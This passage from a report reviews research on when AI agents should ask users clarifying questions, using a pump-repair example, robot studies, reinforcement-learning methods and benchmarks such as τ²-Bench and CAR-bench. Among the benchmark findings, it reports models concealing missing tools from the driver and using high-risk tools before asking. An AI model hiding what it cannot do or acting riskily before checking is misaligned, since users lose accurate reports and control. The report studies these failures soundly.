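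In a second test, 16 people worked on a task of their own and helped the robots when asked. Half of them heard only "Please help me", and the other half heard the specific requests. The share of interventions without an error was 57% with the vague request and 78% with the specific ones. More people who heard the specific requests also solved the problem within the 60 seconds allowed (80% compared with 70%), but that difference could be chance. People who heard the vague request could try one thing after another until something worked. Such trial and error is harmless with table legs but could damage a device with live wiring.

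The robots knew where every part was. An agent working through text does not, so it may write "the white wire" without knowing that there are three. It can use labels printed on the parts and ask the user to say so if more than one thing fits the description. It should avoid names that exist only in its code, which mean as little to the user as "part 2" did to the people in the online test.

### Questions people can answer quickly

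Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, first looked at how people ask questions. Twelve participants watched videos of four unfamiliar tasks, such as stacking coloured circles, and could ask the experimenter anything before and during their own attempts. They asked about 41 questions each in 25 minutes. Of these, 81% could be answered with yes or no, and 62% involved handling or pointing at the objects. An agent without a body can't point, but it can sometimes show which device it means, for example by blinking the light on a board.

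Cakmak and Thomaz then had 18 people teach a robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a drink. Simon asked each person three kinds of scripted questions, two of each kind. It performed a movement and asked whether that was right, asked the person to demonstrate from a new starting position, or asked about a general feature of the task, such as whether it could pour from different heights.

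| Kind of question | Time to ask | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I do it like this?" | 14.1 s | 3.3 s |
| "Can you show me from here?" | 7.4 s | 24.1 s |
| "Can I pour at different heights?" | 9.6 s | 7.2 s |

Thirteen of the 18 thought the questions about features were the smartest. Ten found the questions about a movement the easiest to answer, although the differences in ease weren't statistically significant. The average time for features was long mostly because a few people didn't understand the question the first time. Without them, it was 4.1 seconds. Simon asked each kind of question about only one of the three skills, so the skill itself may explain part of the difference.

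"Is the relay active-low?" is a question about a feature. The message about the hose is closer to Simon's first kind, because the agent does something and asks about the result. This approach takes longer to set up, but the user has less to work out.

A yes-or-no question can also lose information. One participant answered yes to the robot Simon and explained only in the questionnaire that the answer held for a full box of cereal. Some participants didn't trust the robot to understand more than a plain answer. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore suggest that robots learn to interpret answers such as "sometimes". For a pump, "sometimes" may be the most useful answer, because it suggests a loose contact. This is another reason for the agent to let the user add observations it didn't ask about. In *I Can't Help Myself!*, Liang, Ricci and colleagues (2025) had a robot ask strangers for directions in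 a public place, and people gave it some valuable information that the researchers hadn't expected.

### Context, doubt and leading questions

*Phrasing Questions* (Kruijff and Brenner, 2009) argues that a robot's question has to make clear what it is about and what kind of answer it calls for. *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, 2009) studied whether people answer more accurately when a robot adds information to its question. *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data* (Rosenthal and Dey, 2010) reviewed what earlier systems had added, most commonly the system's uncertainty, its predicted answer, a request for feedback, and context, which varied in amount and level of detail.

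*Ask The Right Question* (Goodwin, 2012) summarises two later experiments by Rosenthal's group with 48 people in Pittsburgh. In one, a toy robot watched people build with blocks and asked about colours and shapes. In the other, a mobile robot led people through a building and asked for help finding a room. Participants worked against the clock and could ignore the robot. According to Goodwin, the robots had to put a question in context to get a correct answer, and people took more care when a robot expressed uncertainty. The same combination of details worked best in both experiments, and it led to more accurate answers than a combination chosen by specialists in human-robot interaction. Developers should therefore test their wording on users.

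An agent that includes its own guess in a question risks leading the user. Cakmak and Thomaz noticed that people add "right?" to a question when they strongly expect a yes. "The pump is running now, right?" invites the user to agree without looking. Some evidence suggests that machines lead people less than humans do. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which interviewers mentioned objects that hadn't been in a scene. Witnesses' recall became 40% less accurate when a human asked the questions, but the same script had no effect when a small robot asked them. A chat assistant that writes fluently and is usually right may be more persuasive than the robot was. The agent can avoid the risk by saying what it doesn't know without saying which answer it expects.

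### Espressif's template for a debugging session

In the same workshop as the exercise with the dark light, Espressif teaches a template that a user can fill in when asking an agent to find a fault. Applied to the pump, it might look like this:

- **Expected:** the pump runs from 7:00 to 7:10.
- **Observed:** the log shows "pump on" at 7:00, but no water comes out of the hose.
- **Device:** the exact model of the board and the version of the development software.
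- **Diagnosis:** inspect the pump code and the log, name the most likely cause and cite the evidence for it.
- **Check:** explain one focused test of that cause before editing any files.
- **Fix:** once the user approves the diagnosis, make the smallest change that addresses it, then build and install the firmware.
- **Confirmation:** ask the user whether water now comes out of the hose.

The template is teaching advice, not an experimental result, but it addresses two problems that the agent's tools can't solve. It keeps the log and the physical observation on separate lines, so the agent can't substitute one for the other. It also makes the agent commit to a cause before changing anything. If the agent edits the pin setting, the schedule and the start-up code together and the pump then runs, the user still doesn't know what was wrong, and the fault may return.

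An agent can use the same template when the user hasn't filled it in. It can usually find the software version, the code and the log itself, so it may only need to ask for the "observed" line. For a part that malfunctions, Espressif also lists the circuit diagram and the pin configuration as useful evidence. The workshop advises keeping a log together with the firmware build that produced it. The agent should likewise keep each of the user's reports with the build it describes, because "no water" is of little use if nobody knows whether the user looked before or after the last update.

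Espressif counts a fault as fixed only when it no longer appears under the original conditions, the explanation covers both the symptom and the fix, and any temporary test code has been removed. The user should therefore check that the pump starts on schedule, since a ten-second test with the pin held high wouldn't reveal a wrong clock.

### What a request costs the user

The SACSO project, which built the printer troubleshooter described earlier, considered four factors in the burden of a step: time, the risk of breaking something, money, and the insult of being asked a question such as whether the power is on. Requests that take the same time can differ greatly in the other three.

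| Request | Time | Risk of breaking something | Money | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the power light | Seconds | None | None | Some, if the user has already checked |
| Move the jumper on the relay board | A few minutes | A slip could damage the board | None | None |
| Try another power supply | A few minutes | The wrong voltage could burn out the pump | The price of a supply, if there is no spare | None |

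Whether a request insults the user depends largely on its wording. "Is it plugged in?" suggests that the user has missed the obvious. The agent could instead say, "These plugs can look fully in when they aren't. Please pull yours out, push it back in and tell me whether the light comes on." This gives a reason for the check and spares the user from admitting a mistake. It also produces better evidence, because the user has to touch the plug to follow the request but can answer the question from memory. The agent should still check the conversation first, because even a polite request is annoying if the user has just reported the answer.

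The burden of a question also depends on how busy the user is. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes a robot that guides a visitor to meetings. Its planner can add a penalty each time the visitor answers a question and another if the visitor arrives late. The planner can then weigh the burden of a question against the harm it might prevent, so interrupting a busy visitor can be justified if they would otherwise miss a meeting.

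People also dislike a steady stream of questions, as Cakmak and Thomaz note from their earlier work. That earlier study, *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), compared a robot that asked at every turn with one that asked only under certain conditions and one that asked only when invited. An agent can save its less urgent questions until the user is at the device anyway.

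Whether to ask several questions in one message depends on how likely the first answer is to make the others unnecessary. In the earlier example, going to the pump took 1.5 units of effort and each look took 0.5, so four looks in one trip took 3.5. Suppose the agent asks the most useful question first, then sends the other three together if it still needs them, which happens with probability *p*. The expected effort is 2 + 3*p*, which is less than 3.5 only if *p* is below one half. A message with a condition does better than either: "Is water coming out? If so, you can stop there. If not, please also check these three things." The user makes one trip, and the expected effort is 2 + 1.5*p*.

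An agent can ask several questions in one message if the user only has to look at things to answer them. It should number the questions, because if the user answers four of them with "yes, no, yes", the agent can't tell which one was skipped. If a request changes the device, the agent should wait for the result before it asks for another change.

### When the user has to touch the device

Pressing a button or unplugging a cable can injure the user or damage the device. The agent should first rule out requests that are too dangerous for this user, then compare the rest by cost. The second part of SACSO's cost covers broken equipment, but the agent shouldn't weigh an injury against saved minutes.

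When a request could put the user at risk, the agent should state the hazard and explain how to make the equipment safe before it describes the action, because people often start before they have read to the end. For example, if the agent needs the user to check a pump's inlet for a blockage, it could first write: "The pump can start without warning and injure your fingers. Please unplug it from the wall, put the plug where you can see it, and tell me when you've done that." Only after the user confirms should the agent ask them to look into the inlet and report any blockage. It should add that the pump must stay unplugged until their hands are clear. One message would be quicker, but the agent should send two because the second request is safe only if the user has carried out the first.

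The safe state has to be one that the user can verify. A user told to "make sure the power is off" may turn off the wrong switch, but can easily see that a plug is lying on the floor. The agent also can't make this pump safe through software. It doesn't know the board's polarity, so its "off" command may start the motor. Even with the right polarity, a scheduled run or a restart could switch the pump on while the user is touching it. Some equipment holds a dangerous charge after it is unplugged, so unplugging it isn't enough to make the housing safe to open.

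Requests for measurements need particular care. To measure the voltage of a 12-volt supply, the user has to put the leads in the right sockets on the meter, turn the dial to the right setting and touch the right two points without letting the probes slip. If the leads are in the sockets for measuring current, the meter can short-circuit the supply. A reading of zero might mean that the supply is dead, that the dial is wrong or that a probe isn't touching metal. The agent can ask the user to measure a fresh 9-volt battery first. If the meter shows about 9 volts, the user has the leads and the dial right, and a zero from the supply is then much stronger evidence that it is dead.

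A novice shouldn't take electrical measurements on exposed mains wiring. The agent can often get the same information more safely. For example, a plug-in power meter, which sits between the plug and the wall socket, shows whether a pump is drawing power without anyone touching a wire. If no safe observation is available, the agent can ask the user to bring in an electrician or build something that works in either case.

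A user may also be unable to carry out a harmless request. In Tellex and colleagues' second test, half of the 102 requests were to hand a part to a robot, which people found difficult even after practising. The researchers suggest that the robot could ask people to put the part on the floor nearby instead. The researchers also had to step in 19 times because the robots' hardware might have been damaged, and they propose that robots send such problems to trained support staff.

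## Training agents to ask when it pays

An agent may be able to write a good question but never ask it, because its training rewarded it for answering immediately. Developers can change this by training it on tasks where asking has both a benefit and a drawback. It is hard to choose a reward that makes the agent ask only when the answer is worth the user's effort.

### Why training can favour an immediate answer

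Developers usually train language models on people's ratings of their replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley et al., 2025) argues that such ratings do little to reward questions, because they mostly cover a single reply and a question helps only later. In the paper's example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is complete code based on several guesses, and the other is a question about what the user wants. A language model that scored the replies for helpfulness rated the code higher, although the code was wrong. When the score also covered the next few turns of the conversation, the question scored much higher than the code.

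Training on benchmarks without a user also teaches an agent to guess, even when a real user would gladly answer its questions. Suppose a benchmark awards one point for working pump firmware and has nobody to answer questions. An agent that assumes the pump's control signal is active-high scores 0.7 on average, while one that stops to ask scores 0.

There is some evidence that RLHF makes models ask fewer questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which RLHF was associated with fewer follow-up questions. In a test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o asked for clarification of only 15% of ambiguous questions, but the test didn't compare the same model before and after RLHF, so it can't show whether RLHF was the cause.

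Newer models seem less reluctant to ask questions. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked many questions but missed most of the facts that mattered. For such models, asking the wrong questions may be a bigger problem than asking too few.

Even with a user present, rewarding only the final result may not teach an agent to ask well. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026), the agents' scores rose during training while the quality of their questions stalled or fell. An agent that uses answers poorly gets hardly more reward for a good question than for a bad one, so training does little to improve its questions.

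### Paying for each observation

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned the most. When observations have a price, it makes two choices at each step: what to do, and whether to buy a reading of the state. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, have the agent maximise the *costed return*:

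expected value of Σ γ^*t* (*R_t* − *C_t*).

Here *R_t* is the task reward at step *t*, *C_t* is the penalty for taking a reading (zero if the agent doesn't take one), and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Without a reading, the agent estimates the state from its earlier knowledge and its actions since. In a game of crossing a frozen lake, the trained agent averaged 18.5 steps and 10.5 readings. A standard agent, which reads its position at every step, averaged 14.0 steps. The trained agent took 3.5 fewer readings but 4.5 more steps, which made sense only because steps carried no penalty in this game.

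Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025), in *To Measure or Not*, tested how the price changes what an agent learns. Their agent manages a simulated field of Dutch winter wheat for 47 weeks. Each week, it decides how much nitrogen fertiliser to apply and which of six measurements to buy. One of the six is a random number that has nothing to do with the crop. The weekly reward, in kilograms of wheat per hectare, is

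growth in yield − 2 × kilograms of nitrogen − 10 if any nitrogen is applied − price of the measurements.

They trained ten agents at each price and tested them on weather from years that the agents had not seen.

| Price of a measurement | Measurements per season | Random numbers bought | Median yield (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 143.6 | 23.5 | 7.86 |
| 10 for each | 10.7 | 1.0 | 7.59 |
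| 5 to 25, depending on the effort | 11.6 | 0.2 | 7.46 |
| 60 for each | 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.63 |

When measurements were free, the agents bought the random number about as often as the useful readings. When prices reflected the effort, nearly 90% of purchases were the two cheapest readings, leaf area and soil moisture. These agents yielded about 160 kilograms per hectare more than a fixed fertiliser schedule without measurements (7.30 tonnes), but their measurements cost the equivalent of about 77 kilograms. At a price of 60, the agents almost stopped measuring and did worse than the fixed schedule. They even did worse than agents that could not measure (7.21 tonnes), perhaps because the extra choices made the task harder to learn.

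The penalty for asking in this reward applies immediately, but a question can also make a user less willing to help later. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies an app that encourages people to exercise. The agent can survey users to learn how committed they are, but too many surveys make them lose interest. The paper splits the value of a survey into an immediate effect, which is never negative, and a delayed effect, which can be negative. In simulations based on 42 people, surveying every day worked best if surveys did no harm. If they did, the best policy was to survey either selectively or not at all, depending on the size of the harm and how much the hidden state affected the decision. The selective agent did poorly at first because it could learn about the harm only by giving surveys that caused it.

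### Learning from questions that led to better answers

A language model can ask anything, so training has to show it which questions help. Andukuri and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of an invented user and writes an ideal answer to that user's request.
2. The model in training, a small Mistral model, doesn't see the description. It holds ten conversations, each with up to three questions, with another model that plays the user.
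3. The training program keeps the conversation after which the original model gives the ideal answer the highest probability.
4. The model writes its own answer after that conversation. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the questions and this answer, and repeat the process with other requests and users.

The training data combined 500 everyday requests with 100 invented users. After two rounds, GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original model's in 72% of test cases.

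Two variations did worse. A model trained only on the questions lost the ability to answer. A model trained on GPT-4's ideal answers made up details, because those answers relied on facts that hadn't come up in the conversation. The same could happen to an agent trained to write pump firmware. If a training example ends with correct active-low firmware although nobody has reported the polarity, the agent learns to assert a polarity without evidence.

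STaR-GATE set the length of each training conversation at random, so the model learned what to ask but not when to stop. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) learns from existing conversation logs and uses separate rewards for these two skills. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of good questions rose from 13% to 41%, and the accuracy of its decisions to stop rose from 16% to 93%. Removing either reward made the corresponding skill drop sharply.

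### Scoring the rest of the conversation

Wu and colleagues reward each reply according to how the conversation goes after it. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply. The training program scores every continuation for success at the task and for how well the model engages the user, then subtracts a penalty for length. The reply's reward is the average of these scores, so a question gets a higher reward when its answer leads to better work. Training then makes the model favour replies with higher rewards.

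Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on document editing, coding and maths problems, and compared it with the untrained model, both with and without a prompt that encouraged questions. Code from one trained version passed 13.0% of tests, compared with 11.0% for the prompted model and 9.3% for the original. In maths, the trained version scored 16.5%, the prompted model 12.5% and the original 11.0%.

The trained model also asked more needless questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but failed to answer 28% of the clear ones directly, up from 10%. If one request in ten is ambiguous, the change adds about 4 useful questions and 16 needless ones per 100 requests. The extra questions may be worthwhile if a wrong guess could flood a room, but not if it would only need a quick correction.

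In a writing study with 201 people, participants finished about 10% faster with the trained model than with the original and were more satisfied. Some still complained that it asked for information they had already given. Everyone had to exchange at least eight turns with the assistant, so the study can't show how users would react if they wanted an answer at once.

### Giving credit to a single turn

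An agent scored only on the final result may get no credit for asking a good question. Suppose it asks whether the pump is running, gets the right answer and then makes an unrelated programming error. It scores zero, just like an agent that never asked. Many training methods run the same task several times and reinforce the attempts that beat the group's average, so the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt scores the same. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 31% to 42% of groups early in training on two sets of tasks, and in 76% to 81% on τ²-Bench, a set of service tasks in which the agent and the user can both change things.

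InfoPO therefore also rewards each turn for how much the reply changes what the agent does next. The training program takes the agent's actual next action and calculates its probability twice, once with the reply from the user or tool and once with "No information found" in its place. The reward is

log *P*(next action, given the reply) − log *P*(next action, given the placeholder),

averaged over the tokens in the action. For example, if the report "running" raises the probability of installing active-high firmware from 0.7 to 0.9, the question earns log(0.9 / 0.7), or about 0.25. A question about the colour of the pump's casing earns nothing, because the answer doesn't change the probability. InfoPO adds this reward to the one for the final result, and gives it the most weight when all attempts in a group score the same.

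Kong and colleagues trained two small Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. On collaborative programming tasks, the larger model passed 53% of hidden tests, compared with 24% before training and 46% with the best of three other reinforcement-learning methods. When trained without the reward for the final result, it passed only 29%. On τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, the gain over the best other method was tiny, from 17.5% to 18.1%.

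This reward measures whether an answer influenced the agent, not whether it was true. If a user listens to the wrong pump and reports "running", the question still receives the same 0.25. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead rewards a question for raising the probability of the user's true goal, which is available to the training program. Not asking scores zero, and needless questions tend to score below zero because they add distracting information. With a simulated pump, the program could use the true polarity in the same way, so a misleading answer would lower the question's reward.

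### Holding the agent to a budget

Developers may find it easier to say how often an agent can do something than to put a price on each instance. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, trained agents to settle complaints about food deliveries while giving vouchers in no more than 30% of conversations. The cost here is the vouchers, but the method could also limit questions. It works like this:

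1. A language model plays a customer, with a personality and demands based on real service records, and the agent negotiates with it.
2. The simulated customer rates its satisfaction at the end, and another model grades each of the agent's turns.
3. The training program adds these scores and subtracts a penalty for each voucher.
4. After each training step, the program raises the penalty if the agents are over the limit and lowers it if they are under.

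The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model with difficult customers. The baseline imitated about 2,000 good service conversations.

| Training | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 41.7% | 2.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed penalty | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Reinforcement learning, adjusted penalty | 30.8% | 2.74 |

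The adjusted penalty brought the agent close to the limit, while the fixed penalty made it withhold vouchers it could have given. Satisfaction differed little between the three penalties, and the score of 2.74 varied by about 0.1 between tests.

For a repair agent, the developer could set a limit of one question per job on average. The agent could then ask three questions about an unfamiliar pump and none about a familiar one. But the limit may be wrong. If the agent starts to serve users with undocumented boards, it will need to ask more questions, and a penalty fitted to the old jobs will discourage it from asking them.

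### How training goes wrong

An agent that isn't penalized for asking questions has no reason to leave out useless ones, as the random number in the wheat experiment showed. A sign that an agent is asking about everything is a long list of questions whose answers don't change what it does. A developer can check for this by removing an answer from the record and seeing whether the agent's next action changes.

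In *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023) warn that if the reward for skipping measurements is far out of proportion to the task reward, the agent may never measure or always measure. One of their agents stopped looking during a game of Pong once it expected to win, and usually lost if it was wrong. A repair agent might similarly install its firmware and never ask whether the pump works. Its failures would then fall mostly on users with unusual devices, such as those with active-low boards.

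An agent that has stopped asking questions no longer produces examples from which it could learn that they help. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), the reward for information has no effect if no attempt in a group earns any, so the method first fine-tunes the model on example conversations that contain clarifying questions. Training an agent to ask better questions may not be enough. The models in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) learned to ask much better ones, but stopped too early when they could choose how many to ask.

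The way a training method compares attempts can also discourage asking, even when the penalty for asking is set correctly. Suppose a group of attempts all face the same pump board, and half guess that it is active-high while half ask. On an active-high board, guessing loses 0 units and asking loses 2. On an active-low board, guessing loses 40 and asking still loses 2. Asking is better on average, because 30% of boards are active-low and guessing therefore loses an average of 12 units. But GRPO, the method on which InfoPO builds, divides each attempt's distance from the group's average by the spread of scores in the group. Asking then counts as −1 on an active-high board and +1 on an active-low one, for an average of −0.4, so training pushes the agent towards guessing. Without the division, the average for asking is +5.

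**Asking what a tool could answer.** InfoPO gives a user's answer and a tool's output the same credit and penalizes neither request. An agent trained this way has no reason to read the parts list before asking which relay board the user has. Developers can spot this problem when the agent asks questions whose answers were already in a file or a log. They should penalize questions more than tool calls, since the wheat agents switched to readings with lower penalties when the penalties differed. They should also mix training tasks where a file identifies the board with tasks where only the user can identify it. Otherwise, the agent may learn to always search or always ask.

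**Trusting a user who is never wrong.** The simulated user in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* is a copy of GPT-4o whose instructions include the true intent. In the pump example, an agent trained with such a user learns to install whichever firmware the answer supports. Asking then has no benefit if real users are right 80% of the time. If they are right only 65% of the time, the agent's expected loss is 16 units, compared with 10 for building for both boards without asking. An agent with this problem does well in training but accepts a surprising answer as readily as an expected one.

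Agents can also adapt to the habits of one simulated user. STaR-GATE's 72% fell to 65% and 62% when other models played the user. Simulated users may also make different mistakes from people. When Kong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the user, the same agent's average score on τ²-Bench rose from 17.3% to 21.5%, partly because the weaker model had made errors when using tools. A person is more likely to look at the wrong light. For the pump, a simulator could work out whether the motor is running and then add errors at rates measured in real people. It should sometimes answer "can't tell" or not reply at all, and it should have access to what a user could see or hear but not to the board's polarity.

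### Training, prompting or calculating

Besides training an agent when to ask, a developer can give it instructions in its prompt or have it estimate the value of information before each question.

| Approach | Needed in advance | Needed for each decision | If questions become more costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | Nothing extra | Rewrite the instruction |
| Calculation | Utilities and a query cost | Several model calls and reasonably accurate probabilities | Change one number |
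| Training | Access to the model's weights, many tasks, a reward, and simulated users or logs | Nothing extra | Retrain, unless the model learned to take the cost as an input |

Prompting is the easiest method to try, but it can slow users down. In Wu and colleagues' study, the trained model saved users 10.4% of their time compared with the original model and 15.6% compared with the prompted one. The prompt therefore made users about 6% slower than they were with the original, and some complained of repeated questions. However, these experiments used small models, and a stronger model may follow the same prompt more sensibly.

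Training can teach an agent to recognise when two relay boards look the same in everything it can read, and to ask, but it can't teach the agent to tell them apart. The right number of questions depends on the user's time and the damage a mistake would do. It therefore seems sensible to train the model to choose good questions and interpret the answers, and to let the operator adjust the penalty for each question. A company whose agent handles thousands of repairs can collect enough checked answers for this training, while someone building an agent for a single pump is better off with a prompt and a rough calculation.

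## Testing whether an agent asks well

A test of whether an agent asks well has to measure more than the share of tasks it completes, because an agent might complete every task by asking about everything, and a real user would soon stop answering. The test also needs users who are sometimes wrong or don't reply. Existing benchmarks cover parts of this, and the closest one is about repairing a phone.

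### A phone that only the user can touch

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents as customer support for a phone company. In this dual-control setup, the agent has 13 tools for the customer's account, including ones to look up a phone line and turn on roaming. The user, played by another language model, has 30 tools for the phone itself, 15 that read its state and 15 that change it.

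Formally, this is a decentralised POMDP, a version of the POMDP with more than one player. At each turn, one player either calls a tool or sends a message. Only the player who calls a tool sees the result, so the agent learns about the phone only from what the user writes.

Barres and colleagues built the tasks from small faults, such as a SIM card that is out of place. Each fault comes with functions that cause it, functions that fix it and a check that it has gone. They combined the faults into 2,285 tasks and chose 114 of them. An agent passes if the phone works at the end, however many questions it asked.

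In one task, the user reports that the phone has shown "No Service" for hours. The agent asks whether airplane mode is on and whether there are any signal bars. The user's tool returns ten readings, including an invalid SIM card, but the user reports only that airplane mode is on and there is no signal. When turning off airplane mode doesn't restore the signal, the agent has to ask about the SIM card separately. It might have avoided that question by inviting the user to mention anything else that looked wrong.

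Some tasks also give the user a personality. The "easy" user is a patient 41-year-old office administrator. The "hard" user is a 64-year-old retired librarian who is baffled by terms like "VPN", volunteers nothing and worries that restarting the phone will delete family photos. Agents tended to do better with the easy user. When a task specified no personality, they did about as badly as with the hard user, or worse.

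### From 34% to 99%

When the benchmark appeared in June 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. GPT-4.1 did better on the retail tasks (74%) and airline tasks (56%), in which the user has no tools and only supplies information.

To measure how much harder the tasks were when the agent had to work through the user, Barres and colleagues also ran a version that gave the agent the user's tools and a written summary of the problem. Success was 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini when they had to work through the user. Communication may not explain the whole difference, because the summary also told the agent what would count as a solution.

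Those scores are now out of date. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a page of independent test results, lists JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1% and GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8%. A model that fails one task in 114 scores 99.1%, so the benchmark barely distinguishes the best models now. Current models can evidently guide a cooperative user through repairs, including long ones that the models of 2025 failed to complete.

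The simulated user has probably improved as well. In 2025, reviewers found that it made mistakes in 8 of 50 telecom conversations, and that in 3 of those 8 the mistake made the task impossible. At that rate, even a perfect agent would average about 94%.

The high scores are weak evidence of how an agent would handle users who misreport what they see. The simulated user's instructions forbid it to invent a tool's result, so it may misunderstand a request or leave something out, but it won't misreport by looking at the wrong light. If the device were a pump, a tool would return "not running" and the simulated user would report that.

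The agent also receives a troubleshooting policy with step-by-step procedures for common problems, so it rarely has to work out which observation would distinguish two faults. It can't save the user effort by combining requests, because the simulated user refuses to perform several actions at once.

Barres and colleagues acknowledge another gap. An expert helping a novice has to work out what the novice thinks is happening and adapt the explanation, and the benchmark doesn't explicitly model this. The retired librarian gets flustered, but still gets the same exact reading as anyone else after calling the right tool.

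### Tests with missing or faulty information

Other recent benchmarks take information out of a request or make it wrong. Most of what they remove concerns the user's wishes.

*QuestBench* (2025) uses logic, planning and maths problems that a model can solve by asking at most one question. The planning problems are the closest to cases where an agent cannot observe a physical fact, because part of the starting situation is unknown. Models had trouble choosing the right question even when they could solve the same problem with all the information provided.

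*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 210 questions that fit both an obscure answer and a better-known one. The agent can search the web, ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions, or answer. GPT-5 did best of 17 models but got only 13.7% right, compared with 67.9% when it had the missing details from the start. It could ask useful questions but usually didn't. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 20% to 40% when it had to ask the user at least eight questions before answering.

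Asking more questions doesn't help every model. GPT-4o-mini asked a question in 74% of its turns but got 7% of the answers right. In about 70% of its failures, GPT-5 answered after asking few or no questions. When Claude Sonnet 4 failed, it had usually searched and asked but still chose the wrong candidate. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask more readily, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks.

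Deng and colleagues made sure that every question in their benchmark required the agent to ask the user for a missing detail, so the benchmark can't be used to detect unnecessary asking. The missing detail is about which thing the user has in mind, and the simulated user is given the correct details.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Bench*, took tasks that models could solve and damaged the instructions by changing the goal, altering a value the agent needed, introducing a false assumption or making the wording ambiguous. In tasks on operating systems and databases, each kind of damage reduced the success of seven models by two fifths to a half on average.

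Letting the agents ask questions recovered about 20 percentage points when a value was damaged, but only 8 when the user had assumed something false. Of the four kinds of damage, a false assumption is the most like a false report about a device. Agents may be less inclined to question what the user states as fact. With either kind of damage, the agents used a high-risk tool before asking anything in about 70% of the tasks that involved one.

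Asking can also disrupt the rest of the task. In tasks that used online services, letting agents ask questions lowered their success, by about 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. Some agents stopped formatting their tool calls correctly, and others gave up after a technical error. A test should therefore follow each task to its end instead of stopping once the agent has asked a good question.

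*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) is the best existing test of whether an agent checks the data available to it before asking the user. It gives an in-car voice assistant 58 tools for navigation, charging, windows and other functions. In 50 of the 240 tasks, the driver's request is ambiguous. The agent must resolve the ambiguity from stored preferences or other data if it can, and ask the driver only if it can't. It fails the task if it asks a needless question. It also fails if it takes a wrong action and later corrects it, because an unexpected movement could distract the driver.

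GPT-5 solved 68% of these ambiguous tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 36% all three times. Averages over single attempts hide this inconsistency, which matters to a user who has only one pump. About 90% of the failures that Kirmayr and colleagues analysed came from acting too early. The agent often guessed, or asked the driver, before it had read everything it could.

Another 90 tasks remove a tool, a setting or a result, and the agent passes if it admits that it can't do what the driver wants. In about 70% of the failures analysed, GPT-5 concealed what was missing, for example by not mentioning that it couldn't check the weather. These tasks resemble ones with a hidden physical state, but the agent passes by admitting ignorance, even though a real driver could look out of the window and tell it whether it was raining.

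Later models do better but are still unreliable. On CAR-bench's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46% of the ambiguous tasks in all three attempts. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *TRACE* that GPT-5.5 passed all three attempts on 59.9% of tasks, averaged over the three task types. Adding written guidance drawn from earlier successes and failures raised this to 94.5%, but they had developed the guidance on the same tasks. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the method won the benchmark's competition with a score of 70% on a hidden set of tasks, compared with a baseline of roughly 50%.

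### How often coding agents stop to ask

Data from real use can show how often agents ask, but not how often they should have asked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and the user interrupted it in 7.1%.

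| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The 21% is the most relevant figure for physical devices. It may include both questions such as whether a light came on and requests for logs on a machine that the agent can't reach, and Anthropic doesn't separate the two. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of their interruptions, and some of those were probably answers to questions that the agent should have asked.

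Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect the figures. Claude also classified the reasons itself. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, so they describe older models, and people use the product overwhelmingly for software.

Each time a firmware agent declares a job finished, its developer could record whether the user soon returns to say that the device doesn't work and, if so, whether a question beforehand would have prevented the failure. This would miss failures that users don't report.

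### A test with paired devices

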